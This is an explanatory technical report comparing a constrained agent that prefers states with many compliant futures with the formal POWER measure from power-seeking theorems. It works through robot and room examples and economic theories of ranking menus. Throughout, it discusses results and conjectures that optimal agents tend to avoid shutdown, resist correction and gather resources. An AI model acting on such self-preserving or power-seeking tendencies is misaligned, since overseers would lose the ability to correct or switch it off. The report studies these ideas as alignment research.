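# Counting an agent's compliant futures compared with the formal measure of power in power-seeking theorems

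## What does it mean to prefer states with many compliant futures?

Power-seeking theorems are mathematical results about agents that pursue their goals as well as possible. Roughly, for most goals, such an agent does better by moving to situations that leave many options open, and it usually does worse if it is switched off, because that leaves it none. The best-known results are in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019). People who worry about advanced artificial intelligence cite them as a formal reason to expect machines to gather resources and resist shutdown.

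The agents in power-seeking theorems pursue rewards and have no rules to obey. An agent that counts compliant futures has rules about what it must not do. Among the situations it can reach without breaking those rules, it prefers those from which many possible futures would also break no rule. Both agents prefer to keep their options open, but a result about one may not hold for the other. No published paper appears to compare them directly, so the worked examples below are new and include their steps.

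### A robot with five states

The usual model for such questions is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. For example, a delivery robot on one floor of a hospital can be in the corridor, in the office, on a ramp, in the ward, or off. It has the same three actions in every state: left, right and wait.

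- From the corridor, left leads to the office, right leads onto the ramp, and wait keeps the robot where it is.
- From the office, left leads into a cupboard that switches the robot off for good, right leads back to the corridor, and wait keeps it in the office.
- On the ramp the brakes do not hold. Whatever the robot tries, it rolls into the ward.
- Once off, the robot stays off. The three actions still exist on paper, because the model needs actions in every state, but they all do the same thing.

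A policy picks an action for each state, so with five states and three actions there are 3⁵ = 243 policies. A reward function represents a goal by giving each state a number. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount rate of 0.9, a reward three steps away is multiplied by 0.9³, or about 0.73. The horizon is how many steps ahead one looks. Discounting gives only a soft horizon because, as *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) points out, a delayed reward can still dominate if it is large enough. Counting futures requires a definite number of steps, because otherwise the number of futures usually grows without limit.

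### Obeying a rule and promoting obedience

Suppose we now add a rule that the robot must never enter the ward. This rule is a constraint, which philosophers often call a "side constraint". A constraint forbids certain acts (a prohibition) or requires them (a positive duty), whatever the agent's goals. This one rules out some actions, and the robot chooses among the rest according to its goals.

Wanting as much compliance as possible is different from accepting a constraint, and the two can conflict. Suppose the robot must not enter the ward, but a single trip into it today would let the robot fetch a part for its faulty steering. Without the part, it will drift into the ward ten times next month. Making the trip would reduce the total number of entries but violate the constraint.

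Deontologists, who hold that some acts are wrong however good their results, mostly favour the constraint. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007), the familiar versions of the view hold that agents should simply obey moral norms, and "such norm-keepings are not to be maximized by each agent". A theory that does maximise them is called "utilitarianism of rights", and the encyclopedia classes it with consequentialism, deontology's main rival. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler (1985) defines an agent-centred restriction as one that it is at least sometimes wrong to violate even when the violation would minimise the total number of violations of that same restriction.

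Philosophers disagree more about whether an agent should break a constraint now to prevent its own later violations. Lippert-Rasmussen (1999), in *In What Way are Constraints Paradoxical?*, argues that constraints forbid harming innocent people but do not set us the goal of harming as few as we can. In support, he notes that they forbid harming one innocent person now even to reduce the number one harms overall. But D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, lists several philosophers who think there is a duty to commit a smaller wrong now if that is the only way to keep oneself from committing larger ones later. He also describes an intermediate position, on which an agent should reduce its future wrongs but only by permissible means. The counting agent resembles an agent following this intermediate position in that it never breaks a constraint to raise its count,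 and uses the count only to rank the options the constraint permits.

Even an agent whose goal is to comply need not prefer states with many compliant futures. A robot that never makes a mistake will keep out of the ward just as surely whether it starts in the corridor or the office. It needs only one compliant future, and having more does not improve its compliance. Greenspan (1983) describes a more modest proposal by the philosopher Ruth Marcus, that a moral code should include a second-order principle directing agents to avoid situations where their duties conflict. A similar principle for the robot would keep it off the ramp, where it can no longer comply, but would give it no reason to prefer the office to the corridor.

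### Counting the futures

A compliant continuation is a possible future from a given state, over a stated number of steps, that breaks no constraint. The compliant count Nₕ(s) is the number of compliant continuations of h steps from state s, and two lines define it:

N₀(s) = 1 for every permitted state s

Nₕ(s) = the sum of Nₕ₋₁(s′) over the permitted states s′ that can follow s in one step

The calculation runs backwards from the horizon. With no steps left, each permitted state counts 1. With one step left, the corridor can lead to the office, the ramp or itself, so its count is 3. The office also scores 3 (off, corridor, office). The off state scores 1, because it leads only to itself, and the ramp scores 0, because it leads only to the ward. With two steps left:

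- corridor: 3 (office) + 0 (ramp) + 3 (corridor) = 6
- office: 1 (off) + 3 (corridor) + 3 (office) = 7

With three steps left:

- corridor: 7 + 0 + 6 = 13
- office: 1 + 6 + 7 = 14

The corridor and the office tie at one step and separate at two, so the ranking can depend on the horizon.

These numbers count state paths, the sequences of places the robot passes through. One could instead count action sequences, the strings of left, right and wait that keep the robot out of the ward. The two counts differ wherever several actions have the same effect. Turner and colleagues call two actions equivalent at a state if they give the same probabilities for the next state. All three actions are equivalent when the robot is off, so three steps in the cupboard make one state path but 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 action sequences. The recursion for action sequences is the same except that it sums over actions instead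 of distinct next states. At two steps it gives 6 for the corridor, 9 for the office and 9 for off. At three steps it gives 9 + 0 + 6 = 15 for the corridor and 9 + 6 + 9 = 24 for the office.

| State | N₁ | N₂ | N₃ | Compliant action sequences (3 steps) | Compliant share | Feasible over 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 3 | 6 | 13 | 15 of 27 | 0.56 | yes |
| Office | 3 | 7 | 14 | 24 of 27 | 0.89 | yes |
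| Off | 1 | 1 | 1 | 27 of 27 | 1 | yes |
| Ramp | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 27 | 0 | no |

The compliant share is the fraction of all action sequences from a state that are compliant. If every state has the same number of actions, this is also the chance that a robot choosing uniformly at random stays compliant. The office ranks first by number of compliant state paths and the off state ranks near the bottom, but the off state ranks first by compliant action sequences or by share. Its rank by action sequences depends partly on how many actions the modeller gives the switched-off robot. With a single action, it would have only one action sequence, though its share would still be 1. The share also handles random environments better because it can weight each path by its probability, while the state-path count gives a one-in-a-million path the same weight as a near-certain one.

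Feasibility is the yes-or-no question of whether at least one compliant continuation exists. The ramp shows why it needs separate attention. The robot breaks no rule by stepping onto the ramp or standing on it, but from there it cannot avoid the ward. Massiani, Heim and colleagues point out that, for control systems in general, avoiding forbidden states one step at a time is not enough, because some permitted states lead to failure whatever the controller does. The viability kernel is the set of states from which an agent can avoid failure forever. Here it consists of the corridor, the office and off.

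Adding a positive duty sharply reduces these counts. Suppose the robot must also be in the office at the third step. That leaves 4 of the corridor's 13 paths, 4 of the office's 14, and none for the robot that is off, which can obey every prohibition forever but cannot carry out an errand.

### Why an agent might want a high count

If one compliant future is enough for a perfect agent, a preference for many needs some further source.

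One possible source is error. Suppose the robot intends to wait at every step, but one time in ten its motor picks one of the three actions at random. It then has a 1 in 30 chance of slipping to the right at each step. Starting in the corridor, the robot ends up in the ward within three steps if it slips onto the ramp at the first step (1/30) or stays put and slips at the second (28/30 × 1/30), a total chance of about 6.4 per cent. Starting in the office, it must slip to the right twice in a row, which has a 1 in 900 chance. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) builds on earlier work that rates the robustness of a state by its number of viable actions, those after which the agent can still comply indefinitely. The corridor has two viable actions. The office has three, as does the off state, where a slip does no harm.

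Another reason to prefer states with many compliant futures is uncertainty about future demands. The robot may not know which room people will want it in this afternoon, or which extra rule they will impose. A state with many compliant futures is more likely to include one that meets those demands. Economists call this kind of benefit option value, the extra worth of being able to choose later instead of fixing one option now. For this purpose state paths matter and duplicate actions do not, since twenty-seven action sequences that all keep the robot in a cupboard don't help it do anything elsewhere. Even counting state paths overstates the value of some states. Turner and colleagues show that where an agent can stay in either of two connected states, no reward function makes it uniquely best to alternate between them forever. Alternating between office and corridor adds to the count, but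 for goals given by such reward functions it never beats picking the better room and staying there.

The preference may also come from training. Some methods add a bonus for the entropy of an agent's choices, roughly their unpredictability. Under constraints, this bonus leads the agent to favour states with many viable actions. The agent can therefore end up acting on something close to a preference for compliant futures, even if no one intended it.

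Whether the agent should enter the cupboard depends on which of these applies. An agent that wants to be ready for unknown errands should stay out, while one built only to guard against slips should, given the numbers above, go in.

### From power to counting in two steps

Turner and colleagues measure the power of a state by how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. Their formula for this measure, which they call POWER, also scales for discounting and leaves out the reward for the starting state. If the options at one state include a copy of the options at another, once the states are relabelled, then the first state has at least as much POWER "for most" reward functions. Here "most" means that if one starts with any reward function and shuffles which states carry which rewards in every possible way, the first state has more POWER under at least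 as many of the shuffled versions as the second does. Under further conditions, moving towards the larger set of options also tends to be optimal. Models usually represent shutdown as a state with no way out, and Turner and colleagues conclude that agents maximising their long-run average reward tend to avoid it. They conjecture, but do not prove, that such agents would accumulate resources at others' expense.

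Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that an agent can find something useful for its goals without being willing to do anything to get it. He writes that money would help with many of his own goals, but he still would not rob a bank, because he also values fairness, other people's welfare and the rule of law. The theorems allow a modeller to write such limits into the environment. The first step of the comparison does this by removing the forbidden actions, and then computes POWER in what is left, which is called restricted POWER here.

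In the robot example, the ward is removed first. This leaves the ramp with no permitted action, so the ramp and the move that leads to it are removed too. The corridor keeps two actions, and the office and the off state keep three each. The agent is still an ordinary maximiser, but with fewer states and actions. Massiani, Heim and colleagues treat safety constraints similarly, as an unconstrained problem inside the viability kernel.

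The second step keeps the smaller world and replaces averaged best value with a count of state paths. Over three steps, the corridor now has 11 paths, down from 13; the office has 12, down from 14; and the off state still has 1. The corridor and the office each lose the two paths that end on the ramp, which had broken no rule by the third step but were certain to break one at the fourth.

Taking the steps one at a time shows which of them causes a given behaviour. If a rule forbids taking other people's equipment, neither a reward-maximising robot nor one that counts compliant futures will take it, and the rule is the reason. But if the two robots move through the same three permitted states and still make different choices about the cupboard, the difference comes from the counting.

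## What does POWER measure, and what do the theorems prove?

POWER is the average, over many possible goals, of the best an agent could do from a given state, with two corrections. The theorems compare states by their POWER and actions by how often each is the best choice, and these two comparisons can give different results.

### Building the formula

Turner and colleagues work with a small example in which an agent at a junction has three choices:

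- Left leads to a room with two spots, a and b. The agent can stay at a for as long as it likes, but it cannot stop at b and has to go straight back to a.
- Right leads to a room with spots c and d. The agent can stay at either one or move between them.
- The remaining choice leads to a terminal state, such as shutdown, which the agent can never leave.

Once inside a room, the agent cannot return to the junction.

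Each policy produces a visit distribution, a tally of how often the agent visits each state, with later visits counting for less. A visit t steps from now counts γᵗ, where γ is the discount rate. With γ = 0.9, an agent that stays at state a forever makes 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 discounted visits to a. An agent that starts at a and alternates with state b makes about 5.26 discounted visits to a and 4.74 to b. The total is always 1/(1 − γ), so choosing a policy here amounts to choosing how to divide ten discounted visits among the states. If the environment is random, each visit is also weighted by its probability. Below, an "option" at a state means a visit distribution that some policy can produce from there.

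An option's value for a given goal is the sum of the visits to each state multiplied by that state's reward. Suppose a has reward 0.3 and b has reward 0.8. Staying at a is worth 10 × 0.3 = 3. Alternating is worth 5.26 × 0.3 + 4.74 × 0.8, or about 5.37. The larger figure is the optimal value, V*(a). Averaging V* over many reward functions gives a first measure of how well placed the agent is, whatever its goal.

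Turner and colleagues see two problems with this average. It includes the reward for the state the agent is already in, and the agent has no control over that. It also grows without limit as γ approaches 1, simply because more visits count. Their definition deals with both:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

Here R(s) is the reward at s, and E is the average over a distribution of reward functions, which must be bounded for the average to exist. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the starting state. The remaining rewards start one step later, so they all carry a factor of γ, which dividing by γ cancels. Multiplying by 1 − γ then offsets the growth in the number of visits, so the result is a weighted average of the rewards from the next step onwards, with weights that add up to 1. For the goal above, this gives (0.1/0.9) × (5.37 − 0.3), or about 0.56, which lies between the two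 rewards, as an average should.

### The three rooms worked out

Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1. A single reward averages 1/2, the larger of two averages 2/3, and the largest of n averages n/(n + 1).

An agent in the terminal state can only stay there, so it collects the same reward at every step and the POWER is 1/2. An agent in c can choose whichever of c and d has the higher reward at the next step and stay there forever, which gives a POWER of 2/3.

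Let x be the reward at spot a and y the reward at spot b. An agent starting at a stays there if x is larger, and alternates between b and a if y is larger, collecting y, x, y, x and so on. In both cases the rewards from the next step onwards have the discounted average (max(x, y) + γx)/(1 + γ). The mean of this over x and y is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ).

| State | POWER as γ nears 0 | POWER at γ = 0.9 | POWER as γ nears 1 |
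|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal state | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Spot a (left room) | 0.667 | 0.588 | 0.583 |
| Spot c (right room) | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |

An agent that cares only about the next step does equally well in both rooms, because from either a or c it has two options for where to be next. A patient agent does worse in the left room because, when b is the better spot, the agent can be there only every other step.

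These figures depend on the uniform distribution. If the only possible goal gave reward 1 to the terminal state and 0 to everything else, the terminal state would have a POWER of 1 and both rooms would have a POWER of 0. Turner and colleagues therefore need to generalise over distributions to claim that the rooms "usually" offer more power.

### What "most" means

They do it by shuffling which states carry which rewards. All the shuffled versions of a reward function make up its orbit.

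Without the ward and the ramp, the hospital robot has only three states left. Suppose the corridor has a reward of 5, the office 2 and the off state 0. There are six ways to assign those three numbers to the states, so the orbit has six members. The off state has the 5 in two of them, and the corridor or the office has it in the other four. If the robot cares only about its long-run average reward, it should therefore switch itself off under two versions of the goal and stay on under four.

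An inequality holds for "most" reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many members strictly satisfy it as strictly satisfy its reverse. The same definition covers distributions over reward functions, which can be permuted in the same way, and a single known goal, treated as a distribution with only one possibility.

This is weaker than the everyday meaning of "most", because it holds even when equal numbers of orbit members favor each side. For example, a reward function that gives every state the same reward is the only member of its orbit and favors neither side, so the count is zero to zero and the definition is satisfied. The paper shows that the definition guarantees only that at least half of every orbit agrees with the inequality, counting ties as agreement. The definition also weights every member equally, although, as the paper notes, a designer may be more likely to write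 down some versions of a goal than others.

Rankings built this way compare only two states at a time. Most distributions give the terminal state no more POWER than state a, and most give state a no more than state c. But the two majorities may contain different distributions, so it does not follow that most distributions rank all three states in that order. This problem does not arise when rewards are independent and identically distributed. Shuffling leaves such a distribution unchanged, so its orbit has only one member, and a claim about most of the orbit becomes a plain inequality for that distribution. The table above can therefore rank all three states at once.

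### Why a swap is enough

The proofs depend on a short argument. In the example, let R′ be the reward function R with the rewards of a and c swapped and the rewards of b and d swapped. Let left(R) be the best value the agent can get from a under R, and let right(R) be the best it can get from c under R.

The agent can do anything from c that it can do from a, with the names changed. Staying at a corresponds to staying at c, and alternating between a and b corresponds to alternating between c and d. So right(R′) is at least left(R). Swapping twice restores the original, so right(R) is also at least left(R′).

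Now suppose that the left room is strictly better under R. Putting the inequalities together:

right(R′) ≥ left(R) > right(R) ≥ left(R′)

The right room is therefore strictly better under R′. Every version of the goal that favours the left room has a partner that favours the right one, and no two versions share a partner, so at least as many versions favour the right room as the left. The same argument works for POWER if one swaps the distribution instead of a single reward function.

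Only non-dominated options matter to the argument. An option is non-dominated if, for some reward function and some discount rate strictly between 0 and 1, it is better than every other option from the same state. Staying at a is non-dominated, and so is alternating between a and b, which is uniquely best if only b carries a reward. There are three options from c: staying, moving to d for good, and alternating between c and d. Alternating is dominated, just as it was between the robot's office and corridor.

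One set of options "contains a copy" of another if a relabelling of states turns every option in the second set into an option in the first. Turner and colleagues require the relabelling to be an involution, which means that it swaps pairs of states and leaves any others unchanged. An example below shows that the conclusion can fail without this requirement.

### The results and their conditions

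By Proposition 6.6, if the options at state s contain a copy of the non-dominated options at state s′, then s has at least as much POWER as s′ for most bounded reward distributions, at every discount rate from 0 to 1. If s also has a non-dominated option outside that copy, then at every rate strictly between 0 and 1 it is false that s′ has at least as much POWER as s for most such distributions, so the two states do not tie in general. Spot c meets this extra condition when compared with a, because the agent can move to d and stay there.

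Proposition 6.9 compares two actions at the same state, again at every discount rate. Its basic condition is that the options that begin with one action contain a copy of those that begin with the other. Two conclusions follow, each with a further condition of its own:

- If the agent can never return to the present state after taking the action with fewer options, then the other action leads to at least as much POWER for most distributions.
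- If the agent can reach the states that lie beyond the two actions only by taking one of them now (or an action with the same effect), then the action with more options is optimal at least as often for most distributions.

At the junction, going right meets all of these conditions when compared with going left. Turner and colleagues also give the example of a robot crossing a room with a vase in it. Breaking the vase immediately would strictly reduce the robot's options, so they suggest that optimal policies tend not to do this.

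They admit that these symmetries are hard to satisfy, because one room has to mirror part of another exactly, including how many steps everything takes. Their main result, Theorem 6.13, concerns only where an agent ends up, not when it gets there. It uses long-run patterns, meaning the share of time an agent spends in each state in the limit of infinitely many steps. Suppose that an agent can reach two sets of long-run patterns, that one set contains a copy of the other, and that the patterns in these sets share no states with any remaining non-dominated pattern. Then, for most reward distributions, a policy that maximises average reward is at least as likely to end up in the larger set as in the smaller one.

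Corollary 6.14 is the special case behind the claims about shutdown. If the agent can reach two states in which it could stay forever, then for most distributions a policy that maximises average reward is at least as likely to end up outside the first as in it. If the agent can reach a third such state, the two outcomes are not equally likely in general. The restricted robot has exactly three (corridor, office and off), which fits the tally of four versions to two.

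The corollary covers where an agent settles, but not what it passes through on the way. Turner and colleagues give the example of a robot that could idle in the centre of a room. Most goals will not have it stop there permanently, but it may well cross the spot. An agent that enters a terminal state stays there, so it can avoid settling in that state only by never entering it. In Pac-Man, where one move would kill the player at once and the others leave thousands of long-run patterns within reach, most reward functions favour staying alive, even though most of them look nothing like the game's actual score.

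Theorem 6.13 and Corollary 6.14 require a discount rate γ of exactly 1, the case in which only average reward matters. POWER changes continuously with γ, so an action that leads to strictly more POWER at γ = 1 also does so when γ is close enough to 1. Turner and colleagues leave to future work whether a similar result holds for how often an action is optimal.

### More POWER can be a detour

An action can lead to more POWER than the alternative and still be optimal for fewer goals. Turner and colleagues show this with an environment in which one action leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and the other to a state with POWER 2/3, yet the first is optimal with a probability of only 1/3.

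This layout produces the same numbers. An agent stands in a hall with one door to an attic and another to a landing. It can drop from the attic to the landing, and from the landing to a cellar, but it can never climb back up. It can stay in the attic, landing or cellar indefinitely. Rewards are independent and uniform, and γ is close to 1.

From the attic the agent can settle in the best of three places, so the attic's POWER is 3/4. From the landing it can settle in the better of two, so the landing's POWER is 2/3. But the agent should choose the attic door only if the attic is the best of the three, which happens a third of the time. If the landing or the cellar is best, it should go straight to the landing, because going through the attic would mean spending a step in a worse place. The attic's POWER includes access to places that the agent could have reached more directly from the hall.

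This layout also shows why the relabelling has to consist of swaps. Renaming the landing "attic", the cellar "landing" and the attic "cellar" matches everything the agent could do through the landing door with something it could do through the attic door. If any relabelling were allowed, Proposition 6.9 would imply that the attic door is optimal at least as often as the landing door, which is false. Applying a three-way rotation twice does not restore the original labels, so the chain of inequalities no longer holds.

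Turner and colleagues explain the mismatch this way: POWER depends on the mean of optimal value, while the probability of being optimal behaves more like a median. The two measures agree at a true fork, where two actions lead to sets of long-run patterns with nothing in common and one set contains a copy of the other. They think such forks are fairly common wherever actions are irreversible. The attic example isn't a true fork because its paths rejoin.

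### What the 2021 theorems leave unproved

POWER assumes that the agent finds the best policy for every goal. In Turner and colleagues' lottery example, you pick the winning ticket under some policy, but it would be odd to say that you have the power to win.

The paper gives an example with two roads. One leads to two destinations, both easy to find. The other leads to three, but two of those require a single correct action out of an astronomically large number. With uniform rewards and no discounting, a perfect planner has a POWER of 2/3 on the first road and 3/4 on the second. An agent that has not discovered the rare actions can reach only one destination on the second road, so the reward it can get there averages 1/2. The paper also defines a variant of POWER that uses the best policy the agent knows instead of the best possible policy. By that measure, such an agent should take the first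 road.

Turner and colleagues extrapolate from the results on shutdown to a conjecture about resources, which they state for γ close to 1. Thorstad observes that they suggest this step "without extended argument". None of the paper's theorems includes a second agent, and Turner and colleagues write that they do not yet formally understand if, when or why seeking POWER would disempower anyone else.

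The theorems are also limited to environments with finitely many states, all observable by the agent, and most real tasks don't fit that description. Irregular randomness can break the symmetry the proofs need. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* covers only optimal policies, which training rarely produces. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the approach to many other decision procedures.

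Even where the mathematics applies, it may not help much in predicting behaviour. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) uses a more general model of decisions to defend the idea that power is useful for a wide range of goals. But it also argues that in many situations no suitable notion of power ranks the agent's options, and that in those situations the tendency to seek power does not help predict what the agent will do. On this account, predictions are more likely to succeed where an agent has a chance of absolute or near-absolute power.

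Turner's view of the results has changed. In his dissertation, Turner (2022) wrote that the theorems suggest an agent "would very probably resist correction", since most possible goals conflict with human ones. In May 2023 he added a note to his blog post *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, calling the post "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment" (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend). He objected that the post gives a badly unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in training.

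That is a serious objection to using the theorems to forecast the behaviour of trained AI systems. It matters less here because this report compares an idealised agent that has a reward function with an equally idealised counting agent, to see whether they would behave the same way.

### Applying the theorems once forbidden actions are gone

The proofs don't depend on where the list of available actions came from. If the modeller deletes the forbidden actions, the result is another finite Markov decision process, and the theorems hold for it whenever their conditions are met.

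Every state needs the full list of actions, so the modeller makes each forbidden action do the same thing as a permitted one. In the corridor, for instance, "right" can have the same effect as "wait". The duplicate adds no new visit distribution, so it doesn't change POWER.

To calculate restricted POWER for the hospital robot, let c, o and f be the rewards for the corridor, the office and the off state, again independent and uniform.

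- From the off state, the robot gets f forever. Restricted POWER is 1/2.
- From the office, it can have the best of c, o and f from the next step onwards. Restricted POWER is 3/4 at every discount rate.
- From the corridor, it can stay for c, move to the office for o, or pass through the office and switch off, which is worth (1 − γ)o + γf. Let M be the better of the two plans that use the office. For a given M, the larger of c and M averages (1 + M²)/2, and M² itself averages (4 + γ + γ²)/12. Restricted POWER is therefore (16 + γ + γ²)/24, or about 0.738 at γ = 0.9.

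The office has the highest POWER possible in this smaller world. Turner and colleagues prove that no state's POWER can exceed the average of the largest reward, and that a state reaches this maximum if the agent can get from it to every state in one step and can stay in any of them. They also prove that if the agent can go back and forth between two states in single steps, the two states' POWER differs by at most (1 − γ) times the range of the rewards. For the corridor and the office at γ = 0.9, that limit is 0.1, and the actual difference is about 0.012.

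For a fixed set of states and a fixed distribution of rewards, deleting actions cannot raise POWER, because the agent picks the best option from a smaller set. If the original robot could wait in the ward, it would have four places to settle, and with γ near 1 the corridor and the office would each have a POWER of 4/5. The rule against waiting there lowers both values to 3/4.

Deletion can easily change the ranking, though. If a rule forbids the agent from entering spot d in the junction example, the agent can only stay at c once it gets there. The POWER of c then drops from 2/3 to 1/2, while that of a remains 0.588. Proposition 6.6 still holds, but now in favour of the left room, because a's options contain a copy of c's. A result about the original environment therefore can't be applied to the restricted one without checking the symmetry again. Likewise, Corollary 6.14, which concerns shutdown,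 no longer applies if a rule removes every other place where the agent could settle.

The conditions in the theorems are sufficient but not necessary, so a ranking can hold even when the theorems do not prove it. In the restricted hospital, for example, Proposition 6.6 cannot rank the corridor against the office. Every option starts at the robot's current location, so a copy of the corridor's options at the office would have to swap those two names. The plan "go to the office, then switch off" would become "go to the corridor, then switch off", which is impossible because the corridor has no switch. Yet the office is at least as good for every reward function, since (1 − γ)o + γf can never exceed the larger of o and f.

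The modeller also has to decide which states' rewards to shuffle. Removing the ward and the ramp from the list of states leaves three, and a reward function that gives each a different value has six versions. If the ward and the ramp stay on the list as places the robot cannot reach, a reward function with five different values has 120 versions, including some that give the off state the reward meant for the ward. The theorems hold either way, but "most" refers to a different collection of goals in each case.

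Deleting an action from a state forbids it every time the agent is in that state, but many real rules depend on what has happened before. Suppose the robot may enter the office only once. Whether it may go left from the corridor then depends on whether it has already been in the office, which the state "corridor" does not record. The modeller has to split the corridor into two states, one for before the visit and one for after. Similarly, a rule that the robot must be in the office at the third step would need a step counter in the state.

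Splitting the corridor into two states also raises the robot's restricted POWER. From the corridor before any visit, the robot can settle there, in the office, in the corridor afterwards, or in the off state. If all four rewards are independent and uniform, and γ is near 1, its restricted POWER is 4/5, compared with 3/4 without the once-only rule. The rule only removes choices, but it appears to increase the robot's power because the model now represents one corridor as two states that can have different rewards. If both states must have the same reward, restricted POWER returns to 3/4. The increase of 1/20 comes entirely from how the modeller drew the states. Thorstad exploits this sensitivity by redrawing shutdown as a large network of harmless states.

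## When do counting futures and averaging their value rank states alike?

Once the forbidden actions are gone, every path left in the environment is a compliant continuation, and one can rank states either by counting those paths or by POWER. Economists have argued for decades about a similar choice in how to compare menus, meaning sets of things from which a person will pick one. Some count the items, while others ask how good the best item is likely to be. Nobody appears to have applied their results to POWER, so the calculations below comparing path counts with POWER are new.

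### Three axioms that leave only counting

Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, looked for rankings of menus that satisfy three conditions:

- All menus with a single item offer the same freedom, because none of them offers a choice.
- A menu with two items offers more freedom than a menu with only one of them.
- Adding the same new item to two menus does not change how they compare, and neither does removing an item that both contain.

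They proved that only one ranking does so, the ranking by number of items.

A small case shows how the proof works. By the first condition, the menus {a} and {c} tie. Adding b to both preserves the tie, so {a, b} ties with {b, c}. The menus {b} and {d} also tie, and adding c to both shows that {b, c} ties with {c, d}. So {a, b} ties with {c, d}, even though they share no options, and the same reasoning makes all menus of equal size tie. By the second condition, {a, b} ranks above {a}. Adding c to both preserves the ranking, so {a, b, c} ranks above {a, c}. Since menus of equal size tie, every menu of three ranks above every menu of two. Repeating these steps extends the result to menus of any size.

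Pattanaik and Xu call counting a "naive principle" and present it as a consequence of three plausible axioms, not as a recommendation. *Ranking Sets of Objects*, a survey by Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik (2001), reports the best-known criticism, which comes from the economist Amartya Sen. Sen thought it absurd to say that someone who may only hop home on one leg is as free as someone who may only walk home normally, though each has one option. He is objecting to the first axiom, and Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, finds that this axiom largely determines the result. If one keeps it and weakens the other two, the only rankings left are the count, versions of the count that stop rising at some cap, and a ranking on which all menus tie.

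For an agent that counts compliant futures, the menu is a set of paths, and the first condition means that any compliant future is as good as any other. That is easier to accept than Sen's example suggests, because hopping and walking are equivalent if the rules allow both and all that matters is whether the agent obeys the rules. The condition is much less plausible for an agent that keeps futures open because people may want something from it later, since some futures will serve them better than others.

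Barberà and colleagues report a theorem by Jones and Sugden that rules out one natural way to keep the first condition while adding some concern for quality. Suppose every reasonable person would rather walk than hop. Adding "walk" to a menu that contains only "hop" should then increase freedom, while adding "hop" to a menu that contains only "walk" should make no difference. But if the two one-item menus tie, the menu with both items must rank above the "hop" menu and also tie with it, which is impossible.

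Ordinary people seem to use both approaches, for different questions. In *Freedom counts*, Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues (2025) asked 4,902 people in ten countries to compare menus of hospitals on behalf of others. When asked which menu gave more freedom, a large majority answered as if they were counting the options. When asked which menu was better overall, most people gave answers that fitted rules based on the quality of the hospitals, though people varied a good deal. Still, more than 80 per cent at least once judged a menu better overall because it gave more freedom, even though its best hospital was no better than the other menu's. A count may therefore be a fair measure of what people mean by freedom but a poor guide to how well a menu will serve someone.

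### The expected value of the best item

Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who choose a menu now and an item from it later. Such a person finds a menu at least as good as any smaller menu it contains, and may find two menus combined strictly better than either alone. This second preference would make no sense if she already knew what she was going to want, because the combined menu would then be worth exactly as much as the better of the two. It does make sense if her tastes may change. Sadowski, an economist at Duke University, writes Kreps's formula for the value of a menu A in this form:

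V(A) = the sum, over possible tastes s, of p(s) × the utility of the best item in A under taste s

Here p(s) is the weight on taste s. Foster describes Kenneth Arrow's 1995 proposal to measure freedom by the same kind of sum, with p(s) as the probability of taste s. Economists call the utility of a menu's best item the menu's indirect utility, so Arrow's measure is expected indirect utility.

Foster's example is a film fan who wants dance scenes on some nights and fights on others. Suppose the two moods are equally likely. A dance film is worth 5 to her in the first mood and −5 in the second. A fight film is worth −3 in the first and 3 in the second, and a third film is worth 0 in both. Each film alone averages 0. Having both the dance film and the fight film available averages (5 + 3)/2 = 4, because she can pick after finding out her mood. Adding the third film raises the count from two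 to three but leaves the average at 4, because she would never pick it.

POWER has the same form as Arrow's measure, with the visit distributions available from a state replacing the menu and reward functions replacing tastes. It also adjusts for discounting and the starting reward. So if Arrow's measure sometimes ranks menus by size, POWER may sometimes rank states by their number of options.

Foster finds that Arrow's measure ranks menus by their number of items if three assumptions hold together: every logically possible preference ordering can occur, all orderings are equally likely, and an item's utility under a given ordering is the number of items in existence that it beats or ties with, including itself. Two menus of the same size then have the same expected utility, because renaming the items turns one menu into the other and changes nothing else. A larger menu has a higher expected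 utility, because under some ordering the extra item is the best one.

Suppose that only three items exist and, to keep the sums short, that no orderings have ties. The best item is worth 3, the next 2 and the worst 1. A menu with one item averages 2. A menu with two items contains the best item in two thirds of the orderings and otherwise contains the second best, so it averages 3 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/3, or about 2.67. The full menu is always worth 3. In general, if N items exist, a menu of n items averages (N + 1) × n/(n + 1).

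Foster takes the result as a sign of how unrealistic the assumptions behind counting are. He also describes a method that includes counting and ranking by best value as its two extreme cases. It counts every item, on the menu or not, for which the menu has something at least as good, whatever the chooser's taste turns out to be. If only one taste is possible, this gives the same ranking as the value of the best item. If every taste is possible, meaning that nothing is known about what the chooser will want, it gives Pattanaik and Xu's ranking, which counts the items on the menu.

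### Where the rankings agree

The simplest agreement between path counts and POWER involves an agent that can move to any one of n final states and must then stay there. Let the states' rewards be independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The chance that all n rewards fall below some number x is xⁿ, so the chance that the best one exceeds x is 1 − xⁿ. For a quantity between 0 and 1, the mean is the area under that curve:

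expected best reward = ∫₀¹ (1 − xⁿ) dx = 1 − 1/(n + 1) = n/(n + 1)

This fraction, the same as in the example with ranked items, is the agent's POWER at every discount rate, because the agent enters the best state at the next step and stays there. The number of paths is n, and POWER rises with n, so the two measures rank such states alike. This holds for any distribution in which rewards vary, not just the uniform one, because another independent draw raises the expected maximum.

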